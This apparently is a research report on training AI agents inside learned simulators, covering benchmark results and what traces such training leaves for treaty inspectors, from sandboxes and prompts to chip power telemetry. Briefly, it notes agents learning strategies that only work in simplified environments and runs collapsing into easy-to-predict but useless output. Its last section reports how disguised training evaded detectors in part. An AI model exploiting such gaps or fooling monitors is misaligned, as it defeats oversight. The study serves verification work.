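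*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) tests whether a policy can learn from long episodes inside a learned world model. Agents trained on imagined rollouts usually imagine only 15 to 20 steps at a time, because the model's errors accumulate. In this study, a policy trained entirely inside the model on long episodes of a battle game with ten heroes. The model gave out too many experience points, so the researchers reduced the reward for collecting them. The policy then won about a third of its real games when it played on one of the two sides. The researchers repeatedly retrained the world model on the policy's latest real games, which corrected the model in the situations the policy actually reached, and the win rate rose to 70%.

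### Stronger agents and longer work

Most of the agents in these experiments are small by current standards, with between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen's 397-billion-parameter search agent, gained 3.87 points on WideSearch. That is encouraging for using simulation with strong models, but search is only one skill and is unusually well suited to simulation. No published study compares Sim RL and Real RL on leading models while holding the tasks and rewards fixed.

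Evidence about long tasks is weaker still. Some tasks take hours because the agent takes a few actions and waits a long time for each result, as when it trains a model. Simulation can save most of that time if the predicted results are right. Other tasks take hours because they need hundreds of decisions, each depending on what happened before, so the simulator has to keep its account of the environment consistent for the whole attempt.

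Qwen's OpenClaw training stopped at 50 turns per task. At that length, the simple limit on the gap between simulated and real success is already uninformative unless errors are very rare. LiteResearcher's agent went further in testing, running 35 searches and opening 47 pages on the live web before it found the answer to one question about an obscure author. But it had trained with real pages, and a search agent can recover from a mistake by starting another search.

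An agent that manages a company's servers or accounts has less room for error. Li, Jin and colleagues warn that synthetic environments often simplify real problems, and that agents may learn strategies that work only in the simplified versions. Long assignments give such strategies more chances to fail. A convincing test would be to train one copy of a strong model entirely in simulation and another in real sandboxes, then give both the same several-hour assignments in software neither had seen.

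## Training a model to predict environments can make it a better agent

In the experiments described so far, one model acted and another wrote the responses by predicting what a computer would return. Learning to make these predictions may also help a model choose its own actions better, because it learns where actions lead. Several experiments from 2026 report this effect. It complicates any rule that separates tools from agents by how developers train them, since training that seems to produce only a prediction tool may also produce a better agent.

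### Qwen's prediction-only experiment

One experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests a simulator as an agent. The Qwen team took an internal checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with 35 billion parameters and gave it only the last stage of the simulator's training, reinforcement learning in which each exercise was to predict a single recorded observation. During this training, the model never called a tool or continued to a second turn.

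The team then gave the model tools and tested it on multi-turn tasks without further training. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | Filling in tables from the web | 33.38 | 46.17 |
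| Claw-Eval | Multi-step digital work | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | Multi-step digital work | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls | 62.29 | 71.25 |

The WideSearch score is close to the 45.6 that the same checkpoint reached after 60 steps of training with a live search engine, although the two runs used different data. On BFCL, the score rose by 15.5 points on web search and 13.1 on multi-turn tasks, but by only about 2 on single-turn calls. Prediction training seems to have helped most on tasks where one action affects the next.

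The Qwen team considers the last three benchmarks unfamiliar because the prediction exercises contained no OpenClaw or function-calling data. This is less convincing for BFCL, since the simulator's training covers MCP tools, which agents also use through structured calls.

However, the checkpoint had already gone through continual pre-training and general-purpose fine-tuning, and it solved 64% of SWE-bench Verified before the prediction training began. The experiment therefore shows only that prediction training can improve a model that can already act as an agent. The checkpoint also had room for easy gains, since the standard Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval without prediction training, slightly more than the checkpoint scored after it.

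The team compared the trained model only with the model before training, so part of the improvement might have come from any reinforcement learning that rewards careful reasoning, whether or not the task was prediction. Lyu and colleagues' agent, for example, gained 10 points on τ²-bench after training only on maths and search problems. Training the same starting model on such problems for equally long would have shown how much prediction contributed.

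### Predictions in the agent's reasoning

The Qwen team thinks the model improved because it learned to predict the result of a command before running it. In their example from Terminal-Bench, the agent has to set up a mailing list on a mail server called Postfix. Both versions of the model got the same error, because Postfix rejected the list's address as unknown.

Before prediction training, the model reasoned that Postfix determines where to send a message before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After training, the model correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address before reading those settings. The model then added the address to the table of valid recipients and passed all the tests.

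To see whether this was typical, the team compared the explicit predictions in the model's reasoning with what the environment returned. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This only suggests that better prediction caused the higher scores, though the team call it direct evidence. A better agent may get into fewer confusing situations, where results are hard to predict. Giving both versions the same situations would have been a fairer test.

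### Rewarding prediction instead of success

A smaller study has some of the controls that Qwen's experiment lacks. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), Yu, Peng and colleagues let a model act in an environment, record what happens, and then practise predicting the recorded observations. A separate embedding model $E$ converts the predicted observation $\hat{o}$ and the real one $o$ into lists of numbers. The reward is 1 if

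$$1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}), E(o)\big) < \tau_d$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\tau_d$ is a small threshold. A prediction can therefore earn the reward with different wording, as long as it means nearly the same thing. Whether the agent completed its task has no effect on the reward.

The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench.

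| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Same data, reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The format-only run used the same data and amount of training but hardly improved the agent. This is good evidence that the gains came from learning to predict the environment rather than from seeing more of it or writing tidier output. On τ²-bench, prediction alone did as well as training on task success, but on ALFWorld it added only about 20 points, while training on task success added 68.

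The agents learned, among other things, which actions the environment accepts. Their share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, although the training never penalised such calls.

The results depended heavily on the training method, and also on the starting model. Supervised prediction on the same recordings, which taught the model to reproduce the exact text without reasoning first, made both agents worse. Qwen2.5-7B improved on the household tasks of ALFWorld but struggled to turn what it had learned into better decisions on τ²-bench, where two stronger models improved substantially. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model may already need enough reasoning and agentic ability to benefit from the training.

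### Adding prediction to agent training

Developers can also train a model to act and predict at the same time. In ordinary GRPO, the agent reads the terminal's output but the update adjusts only the probabilities of its own actions. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a second loss on the terminal output in the same rollouts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$$

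Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$ is the same kind of prediction loss that trains a world model, and $\lambda = 0.05$ keeps it from dominating. The agent can then learn even from tasks where all its attempts fail. This is useful for a model like Qwen3-8B, which often succeeded in fewer than 15% of its training attempts.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the added loss raised Qwen3-8B's score from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17%, and Qwen3-14B's from 5.17% to 10.79%. Both scores roughly doubled, but from a very low base. With 89 tasks and five attempts at each, the smaller model went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23. A version of Qwen3-8B that had first imitated expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35. *Tmax* (2026) reports 33% on the same benchmark for a 9-billion-parameter agent trained on task outcomes alone, so better training tasks can matter far more than a prediction loss.

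Shrivastava and colleagues then took their best 8-billion-parameter agent, which had already had 500 steps of training with rewards, and trained it further without rewards, solely on predicting the results of its own commands. Its success rate rose by 3.8, 10.0 and 5.2 points on three sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 on a fourth. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results found during each run.

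When the weight on prediction was too high ($\lambda = 0.2$), some runs collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless. Training a model to predict the results of its own actions can change how it acts, in addition to what it knows.

Later results are mixed. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested the *ECHO* method from four starting points. Compared with plain GRPO, ECHO slightly raised single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench in two cases and lowered it in the other two, once from 12.3% to 9.6%.

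Their own method adds the prediction loss earlier, while the model is still imitating recorded attempts. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 7.2%, against 5.6% for one that had imitated only the actions. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored slightly lower than its actions-only counterpart on a single attempt, 11.0% against 12.3%, but solved 24 different tasks instead of 21 when given 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues find that an agent trained with the prediction loss varies its command arguments and file paths more, so repeated attempts explore more possibilities.

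### Agents need world models, but world models need not be agents

The Qwen team support their approach by citing *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025), which proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Someone who gave the agent goals and watched its actions could work out the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

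The proof assumes that:

- the agent can see the complete state of the environment, which has a finite number of states, and can get from any state to any other;
- the agent takes a goal as input and always chooses the same action in the same situation;
- for a large and varied set of goals, including ones with several steps, the agent's chance of success is never far below the best possible.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 presses: the door opens at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. If the agent chooses "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 29 and "at most $k$" for $k$ from 30, the probability must be close to 0.3. The estimate is approximate because a good but imperfect agent might choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally likely. For goals of depth $n$, a measure of how much planning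 they need, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error requires goals about four times as deep.

Real computers don't satisfy these assumptions, because a terminal shows little of the machine's state and an agent can't always recover a file it has deleted. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), by Cifuentes, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model of the environment.

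The converse doesn't follow, because transition probabilities describe where each action leads but don't supply a goal or a way of choosing between actions. A perfect model of what a delete command does could be part of an agent that deletes everything or one that deletes nothing, or it could exist without any agent. The theorem also doesn't imply that prediction training will improve an agent, and in Yu and colleagues' supervised run, that training made the agent worse.

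The term "world model" adds to the confusion because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, researchers use it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The theorem concerns knowledge that an observer can infer from an agent's choices, not the ability to write out what a terminal will print. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3-8B to imitate actions more than tripled its score on Terminal-Bench, but this kind of training made models worse at predicting terminal output.

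### Agent training under another name?

One could conclude that prediction training is a form of agent training. The exercises come from recordings of agents, and the model has to learn what each action does, which is much of what an agent learns from practice. Yu and colleagues' format-only control supports this view, as do Qwen's large gains on multi-step tasks. If it is correct, a developer could describe a training run as building a simulator and also produce a more capable agent.

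Alternatively, learning to predict environments may give a model general knowledge, much as reading a Postfix manual would, and the model may become an agent only with further training or a surrounding program. Such a program could be short, like the loop that Bengio and colleagues warned could turn Scientist AI into an agent. It could use the model to predict the results of several commands, then run the one whose result best fits a goal. But access to predictions isn't always enough. The Qwen team cite Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that current agents fail to make good use of a world model given to them as a tool.

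The evidence favours the second view. Every model that improved had already learned to follow instructions, and the weakest one struggled to transfer its knowledge to the harder benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on terminal output alone, and the share of Terminal-Bench tasks it solved fell from 2.7% to zero. A model that had first learned to act fell from 9.2% to zero after the same training. These models may have learned to write terminal output instead of commands, so the zeros don't prove that they learned nothing useful for acting.

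The second view is only mildly reassuring to someone writing a rule about agents, though. General fine-tuning is a normal part of building a language model, so a developer training a simulator will often start with a model that can already act. Qwen's checkpoint needed no further training to use what it had learned, only a program that carried out its commands. Testing the finished model's ability to act would reveal an improvement that a description of the training method might miss.

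To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to start with a model that has had no fine-tuning and as little exposure to agent recordings as possible. They could use reinforcement learning to train one copy to predict observations with reasoning. A second copy would get the same amount of training on questions about manuals for the same software, and a third would get the same amount on the first copy's recordings, but with the observations matched to the wrong actions. Researchers would then test all three on the same multi-turn tasks, first without further training and then after training them to imitate 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of how to act.

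If prediction is a form of agent training, the copy trained to predict environments should be able to act without demonstrations, or with far fewer than the other copies need. If prediction mainly provides knowledge, that copy should need about as many demonstrations as the copy trained on manuals.

Zhang and colleagues have run parts of this experiment, using supervised training on a model that already had general fine-tuning. The model trained to imitate actions and predict observations solved 7.9% of tasks when the observations were correct and 3.7% when they were mismatched. It also solved 7.9% when it predicted unrelated computer logs instead, so the mismatched observations probably did harm by teaching the model false consequences of actions. Reinforcement learning on the version trained with unrelated logs would show whether the later benefits depend on predicting the consequences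 of actions or only on practice with this kind of text, but the researchers don't report it.

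## What traces remain when no sandbox runs

A training run's footprint is the traces it leaves in software, networks, hardware and records. The claim about inspection is that training an agent in simulation leaves no containers or network traffic. How far that is true depends on who runs the simulator and how much of the environment it replaces.

The systems described so far suggest four set-ups. Amazon and DeepSeek use real sandboxes. Simia comes closest to using a simulator at an outside provider, because OpenAI's o4-mini wrote its tool responses. TRUSTEE's simulator runs on the developer's own machines, next to the agent. SWE-World is a hybrid that simulates program output and test results but keeps a sandbox for files.

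### Seven layers, four set-ups

The table covers only the agent's own training run and assumes that wherever a model generates the tool responses, a model also determines the reward. D marks something a paper documents, and I marks an inference from the system's design.

| Layer | Real sandbox | Simulator at an outside provider | Simulator on the developer's machines | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
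| Container images and registries | An image for each task or repository (D) | No task images (D) | No task images (D) | No image for each repository (D) |
| Running processes | Up to thousands of sandboxes at once (D) | Training program (I) | Training program and inference servers (D) | File sandboxes and inference servers (D) |
| Outside network traffic | Depends on the task (D) | A request for every tool response (I) | None needed (I) | None needed (I) |
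| Traffic inside the data centre | Commands and output between AI chips and ordinary processors (D) | Little beyond the training program's own (I) | Actions and responses between two models (I) | Both kinds (I) |
| Accelerator use | Agent (D) | Agent, with the simulator on the provider's chips (I) | Agent and simulator (D) | Agent and two simulators (D) |
| Stored files and logs | Tasks and tests (D), rollouts (I) | Tool descriptions and prompts (D), rollouts and the provider's copies (I) | Tool descriptions and prompts (D), rollouts and simulator weights (I) | Repositories, tests and prompts (D), rollouts and simulator weights (I) |
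| Contracts and staff | Rented servers and engineers to maintain them (D) | Account and invoices (I) | People who write and check prompts (D) | People for both jobs (I) |

### Images, processes and traffic

The clearest difference is in the container images. Each of Amazon's coding tasks has its own image, and a registry (a store from which machines download images) may hold thousands. Sun and colleagues built SWE-World, which uses one general-purpose sandbox for every repository, partly to avoid the work of storing and distributing these images. Simia and TRUSTEE need no task images because their tools exist only as text. An inspector might still find containers in any of these set-ups, since many developers also package their training software in them, but there would be few, and they would stay the same from task to task.

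A real run also starts and deletes sandboxes constantly, each with its own command line and test programs. In a simulated run, the main processes are the training program and one or more inference servers, which keep a model loaded and answer requests. Tang and colleagues used vLLM, a common open-source inference server. Sun and colleagues started both of their simulators as inference services before RL began. Such servers are weak evidence of agent training because every company that offers a chatbot runs them too.

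The amount of outside traffic depends more on the task than on whether the environment is real. An agent that practises with a live search engine sends out many queries, while a coding agent can work in a real container with outbound traffic blocked. A lack of outside traffic therefore doesn't imply a simulator.

A simulator hosted by an outside provider may produce more outside traffic than a real sandbox. In Li, Inan and colleagues' RL experiments, the simulator, o4-mini, read a prompt of up to 60,000 tokens in every round, including the whole interaction so far. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models itself, so their requests may have stayed within one company's network. Most other developers would have to send the full text to an outside provider, and an observer on the network would see many encrypted requests to a popular service.

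When the simulator runs on the developer's own machines, the agent's actions and the simulated responses stay inside the data centre and may not cross its network. TRUSTEE ran on a single eight-chip server, so the agent and its environment could exchange text within one machine. A hybrid system sends file commands to its sandboxes and sends everything that needs simulating, along with the relevant code, to the inference servers.

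### Chips, files and people

When an outside provider runs the simulator, the computation happens on the provider's chips, and there is probably an invoice for it. The developer's own chips do no more work than they would with a real sandbox.

Simulation can leave large files. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a system for training agents to make tool calls in parallel. Its simulator rejects invalid calls with fixed rules and answers valid ones with a language model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses. A cache stores real responses and adds simulated ones, so the system can reuse answers instead of regenerating them. The project also includes a library of 50,011 tool descriptions in 52 categories, each with a name, an explanation and a list of parameters. The method uses all these files, just as DreamGym uses its growing store of past transitions.

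The people who do the work also leave traces, and they remember what they did. For their real-environment baseline, Chen and colleagues rented servers from Amazon's cloud service and restarted them by hand after each pass through the tasks. Simulators need a different kind of work. The Qwen team had an automated system write twelve versions of the simulator's prompt for a domain, ranging from about 30 lines to about 1,100, and human reviewers approved each one. The people who do this work know what the simulator is for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective because they have strong precedent and can check a wide range of claims, including how a company develops its models.

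The "no footprint" claim is right only for a fully simulated rollout on the developer's own machines, and only in that such a rollout needs no task container and no outside traffic. The rollout still needs inference servers, tool descriptions and simulator prompts, and it produces a record that the update stage has to read. It also needs a source of reward, which requires more inference if a model supplies the reward, or part of a sandbox if a test has to run.

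The hybrid doesn't fit the claim even in those two respects, because its file sandboxes can still be found. Hybrids may also become harder to classify. The Qwen team propose a router that would choose between the simulator and the real environment for each of the agent's actions. The number of sandboxes would then vary during a run as the router balanced cost against fidelity.

### From processors to accelerators

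Real sandboxes run on ordinary processors, while a simulator runs on accelerators, the AI chips that also train the agent. Figures in *Qwen-AgentWorld* can be used to estimate this extra load. The recordings in the simulator's RL training set average 19,443 tokens and 13.4 turns. The estimate assumes that an agent's rollouts have the same averages and that one training step uses 512 of them, for example eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. The 512 figure does not come from Qwen.

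Before each response, the simulator needs to take account of everything that has happened so far. An inference server can cache its work on the earlier text, in which case it processes each token once:

$$512 \times 19{,}443 \approx 10 \text{ million tokens}$$

Without a cache, the server starts again from the beginning on every turn. If the text grows steadily, its average length over the rollout is half its final length, so the total is

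$$512 \times 13.4 \times \frac{19{,}443}{2} \approx 67 \text{ million tokens}$$

Individual domains differ widely from these averages. Terminal recordings average 5,805 tokens and 12 turns, which gives 3 million tokens with a cache and 18 million without. MCP recordings average 62,702 tokens and 28.9 turns, which gives 32 million with a cache and 464 million without. Because rollouts with more turns also tend to be longer, adding up the domains separately raises the overall uncached figure from 67 million to about 83 million. Even that is probably too low, because tool descriptions fill much of an MCP prompt from the first turn.

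The estimate also leaves out the simulator's reasoning. The 512 rollouts require about 6,900 responses, so every 1,000 tokens of reasoning per response would add almost 7 million tokens, which would take longer to generate than to read. Qwen's simulator can reason at length. In 129 samples of its reasoning, the word "Wait!" appeared an average of 10.4 times per response, usually before a correction.

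A common approximation is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time. Processing 10 million tokens would therefore take about $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and 67 million would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible rate for one modern AI chip, this is 14 minutes of chip time with a cache and 95 minutes without.

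The simulator's computing load is modest in absolute terms but large compared with the agent's. In Qwen's OpenClaw experiment, the agent used 3 billion parameters at a time. Running and then training it on 10 million tokens would take roughly eight operations per parameter per token, or $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ in total. By this estimate, the simulator did more than half the computation in the training run, even with a cache. A real sandbox would not have used accelerators for this work.

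An inspector who only counted chips might not notice that a simulator had replaced the sandbox. Tang and colleagues gave four of their eight chips to the simulator, while the other training methods in their comparison used all eight for the agent, so the server would have looked equally busy in both cases. Inference alone wouldn't be a clear sign of simulation either, because an agent in a real sandbox also uses inference to choose its actions.

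However, simulation moves the environment onto chips that proposed inspection schemes would cover. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips and excluding other kinds, as US export controls already do. Such a scheme would probably leave out the ordinary processors that run sandboxes. Inspectors would already have counted the chips running a simulator, but they would need power measurements, telemetry or other evidence to tell the simulator's work apart from other inference.

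### Whether simulation saves anything

Chen and colleagues report that on WebArena, DreamGym cut training effort to between a third and a fifth of what RL in the real environment needed. Their measure includes GPU hours and the time spent collecting rollouts. The Qwen team, however, write that their simulator is "Not for Cost Reduction".

Both can be right, because the savings depend on what the simulator replaces. WebArena was unusually hard to run in parallel. Despite considerable engineering effort, Chen and colleagues could run only four servers, which limited them to four rollouts at a time. GPUs waste a lot of time waiting for so few servers, and a simulator that handles many requests in parallel removes that wait. The saving would probably be much smaller on a platform like DeepSeek's, which can hold hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

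Simulating a command that lists a directory could easily take more computation than running it, since a processor finishes the command almost instantly while a language model may have to process thousands of tokens. The Qwen team accept this kind of overhead because their simulator can create rare failures and imitate systems that a developer couldn't safely or legally practise on, such as proprietary software or services where mistakes are irreversible.

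An inspector can't assume that a simulated run will use more accelerator time than a real one. The simulator adds work, but replacing a slow environment may shorten the run enough to offset this.

### One run or a whole project

Everything so far concerns only the agent's training run, but projects often have stages before and after it. Developers may have trained the simulator on recordings of real software, and they usually test the finished agent in a real environment. Both stages leave the traces of a real sandbox. SWE-World, for example, used Docker for both.

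The recordings can come from another developer, since anyone can download trained simulators such as SWE-World's. TRUSTEE needed no recordings, only an ordinary open-weight model and a public collection of tool descriptions. If a developer used such materials, an inspector could examine every machine it owned without finding a sandbox that had contributed to the simulator. The inspector might find a record of the download and a copy of the weights, but ordinary research could leave the same traces.

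Testing is harder to separate from the project, because without it a developer doesn't know whether the agent's skill transfers to real software. Someone else, such as a customer or an independent evaluator, could do it, but the developer would presumably want the results, which are also records. A developer that does its own testing may need few sandboxes. Amazon used 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 25,000 per run. Testing an agent once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would take about 1,000, if each attempt used one sandbox for the agent and another for grading.

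A short final phase of training in real environments, like the roughly 500 attempts that followed DreamGym's simulated training, would be similarly small. Inspectors could therefore find some sandboxes at a developer whose agent had learned almost entirely in simulation, and the number of sandboxes would be a poor measure of how much agent training had taken place.

Finding no sandboxes at one site is much weaker evidence about a whole project than about a training run. To reconstruct the project, an inspector would have to find out where the simulator came from, what its training data contained and who tested the agent.

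### Reading prompts and transcripts

Prompts and transcripts would be more direct evidence than hardware on some of those questions. The terminal prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* begins "You are a Terminal World Model". Prompts like this also describe the agent's tools and the simulated computer, and may include the answer to the task or the final state that counts as success.

An inspector could learn from a library of tool descriptions what range of work the agent was practising and on which systems. Descriptions of calendar and weather tools suggest an office assistant. If the library held detailed imitations of server-management tools, the agent was probably practising server administration, and the inspector would have different questions about it.

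Transcripts show what the agent did with the tools. A single transcript is weak evidence of training, because a developer testing a finished product or collecting examples of customer service would produce a similar one. Training leaves a pattern across many transcripts. GRPO, for example, produces groups of scored attempts at the same task, made by a model that changes slightly after every update. If the records identify the model version, an inspector could follow its progress from early failures to later successes. Transcripts without rewards or version numbers would be much harder to interpret.

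The same pattern helps distinguish training an agent from training a simulator. Both can leave records that alternate between actions and observations. But in training, Qwen's simulator added one observation to an existing recording, while an agent chooses its own actions until the attempt ends.

It may be impossible to tell from an agent's transcript whether a computer executed its commands, because a good simulator writes what a real terminal would have written. Sometimes the content reveals the simulation, as in one of Qwen's invented worlds, where 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. The simulator's own reasoning, if the developer has kept it, is more reliable evidence because it can contain notes that no real database would produce. In Qwen's search environments, the reasoning covers how to avoid revealing the answer, and in Simia's, it includes a note that a missing customer record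 has to be made up.

An inspector might also want to know whether the transcripts are complete. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done and a verifier checks it. In principle, the inspector could compare the length of the transcripts with the chip time listed for a simulator. But in the worked example, caching alone changed the number of tokens processed by a factor of almost seven, so the comparison would be of little use unless the inspector also knew how the inference server was set up and how much reasoning the simulator did.

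Reading transcripts is also intrusive because they may contain trade secrets, such as tasks and success criteria that a developer has spent months designing. If a simulator starts from real recordings, its transcripts may also repeat personal information. Scher and Thiergart mention giving verifiers temporary access to code, and a similar arrangement seems feasible for a sample of prompts and transcripts. The verifiers would need to choose the sample themselves, and the developer would have to trust them with it.

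### A rule about interaction

A rule that defined agent training by its use of containers would miss agents trained against a simulator and include much ordinary software testing. A better rule would describe the interaction that sandboxes and simulators both provide. It could cover any training in which a model chooses actions over several turns, receives a response to each, and has its weights adjusted according to how the attempt went. It would have to state that the response can come from an executed program, another model, a stored record or a person.

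The table compares the two definitions.

| Activity | Rule about containers | Rule about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| RL in real sandboxes | Covered | Covered |
| RL against a simulator | Missed | Covered |
| Testing a finished agent in containers | Covered | Not covered, because no weights change |
| Training a chatbot with a simulated user | Missed | Covered, unless actions must be tool calls |
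| Imitating recorded attempts by other agents | Missed | Missed |
| Training a simulator on single predictions | Missed | Missed |

Neither rule covers imitation or training on single predictions, and both are important. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement in SWE-World's larger agent, and training on single predictions made Qwen's model a better agent. To cover imitation, a rule would need to include recordings of agents as well as live interaction. Covering prediction would be harder, because the rule could then apply to any model that learns from computer logs.

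It is also hard to set a threshold for the number of turns. TRUSTEE limited its agent to six turns per attempt, while Qwen's OpenClaw agent had up to 50. A threshold of ten would leave out TRUSTEE, although its agent improved at multi-turn tool use. A threshold of two would include assistants that look up one fact before answering, and most people would call those tools. Aguirre's criterion of many-step tasks without significant human oversight avoids a fixed number, but an inspector would have to read each set of tasks to judge whether it qualifies.

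A list of forbidden tools would soon be out of date. The Qwen team suggest that a simulator could invent new tools while the agent trains, so there would be no fixed set beforehand. A better rule would require records of the tools the agent used. Developers need a rollout for training only until they have updated the model on it, so an inspector can't count on finding old rollouts unless the rule specifies which records developers must keep and for how long. At a minimum, they would need to keep the simulator's prompts, the tool descriptions, and a sample of rollouts with their rewards and the version of the model that produced them.

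## What power, telemetry and recomputation can reveal

Prompts and transcripts help an inspector only if the developer keeps them and hands over the right ones. Hardware measurements could provide evidence that depends less on the developer's honesty. Accelerators draw power in different patterns when training a model than when running one, so a power meter might reveal training at a site with no sandboxes.

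### Three questions about a training run

Such a measurement could replace the missing evidence of sandboxes only if it answered the questions that matter for a rule about agents:

1. Is the developer training a model, or only running one?
2. Does the training use reinforcement learning?
3. Does the training teach the model to act over many turns?

Whether training uses reinforcement learning and whether it teaches a model to act over many turns are separate questions. Qwen's simulator learned single predictions by reinforcement learning, while SWE-World's agent first learned to act over many turns by imitation.

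### How training and text generation load a chip

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The optimiser update then changes the weights. Running a finished model requires only forward passes, so training uses about three times as much energy per token, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Power also dips briefly during the optimiser update, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving data to and from memory. When many chips train one model, they pause about once a second to exchange results, and the whole cluster's power draw dips each time.

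When generating text, a chip first reads the prompt in large blocks, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the reply one token at a time and spends much of this phase waiting for data from memory.

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text during rollouts and running training steps during updates. If the same chips do both, their load should switch between the patterns typical of generation and training.

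A simulator increases the share of text generation. In the earlier estimate for Qwen's OpenClaw experiment, the simulator needed $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations and the agent $2.4 \times 10^{17}$, about a quarter of them for generating text and the rest for updates. In units of $10^{17}$ operations, the updates' share of the accelerator work without and with the simulator is

$$\frac{1.8}{0.6+1.8} = 75\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.8}{0.6+1.8+3.4} \approx 31\%$$

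Simulation therefore makes the run as a whole look less like training, and any chips that only run the simulator never perform weight updates.

### Four ways of measuring

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report about once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs of training, text generation and other computing. This method adds almost no overhead and reveals nothing about the model's data. However, the operator's own software collects the readings and could report false values, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet.

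In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. An inspector could own the probe but would need physical access to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI, and tested their classifier on models left out of its training data.

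Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but taught the detector only from recordings of the operator's declared work, not what training looks like. The detector flagged anything that looked different from the declared work. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings.

A meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install than one on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the cycle that appears when many chips train together. Its frequency drifts, so they split five minutes of readings into $N = 36$ overlapping frames and search for the path of frequencies $k_1, \ldots, k_N$ with the highest score:

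$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

$L_{k,j}$ measures how far the signal at frequency $k$ stands out in frame $j$, and the second sum penalises jumps between frequencies. A slowly drifting cycle gets a high score, while random fluctuations rarely line up well enough to get one. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

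| Study | Hardware | Training detected | False alarms | Reinforcement learning tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight chips together | 98.9% | 3.06% | No |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy over all classes | Included in the 3% of errors | No |
| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% of windows when writing text, 0.1% when idle | No |
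| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows | No |

These results are impressive, but even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem for continuous monitoring. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judged every 30-second window separately, a rate of 3% would produce almost 90 false alarms per chip per day. They note that a regulator can adjust the threshold. Combining windows also helps. Kimpson's monitor, which required three flagged windows out of five, raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was writing text for only about half an hour of that, so the result is weak evidence about a busy service.

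Detection was also less reliable when the researchers disguised the training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43–87% of cases when it had not seen the disguise before and the disguise's designer knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48–88% of their hardest cases, or at least 98% with an additional rule. In the data-centre study, the best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a small test, that disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed for the same result.

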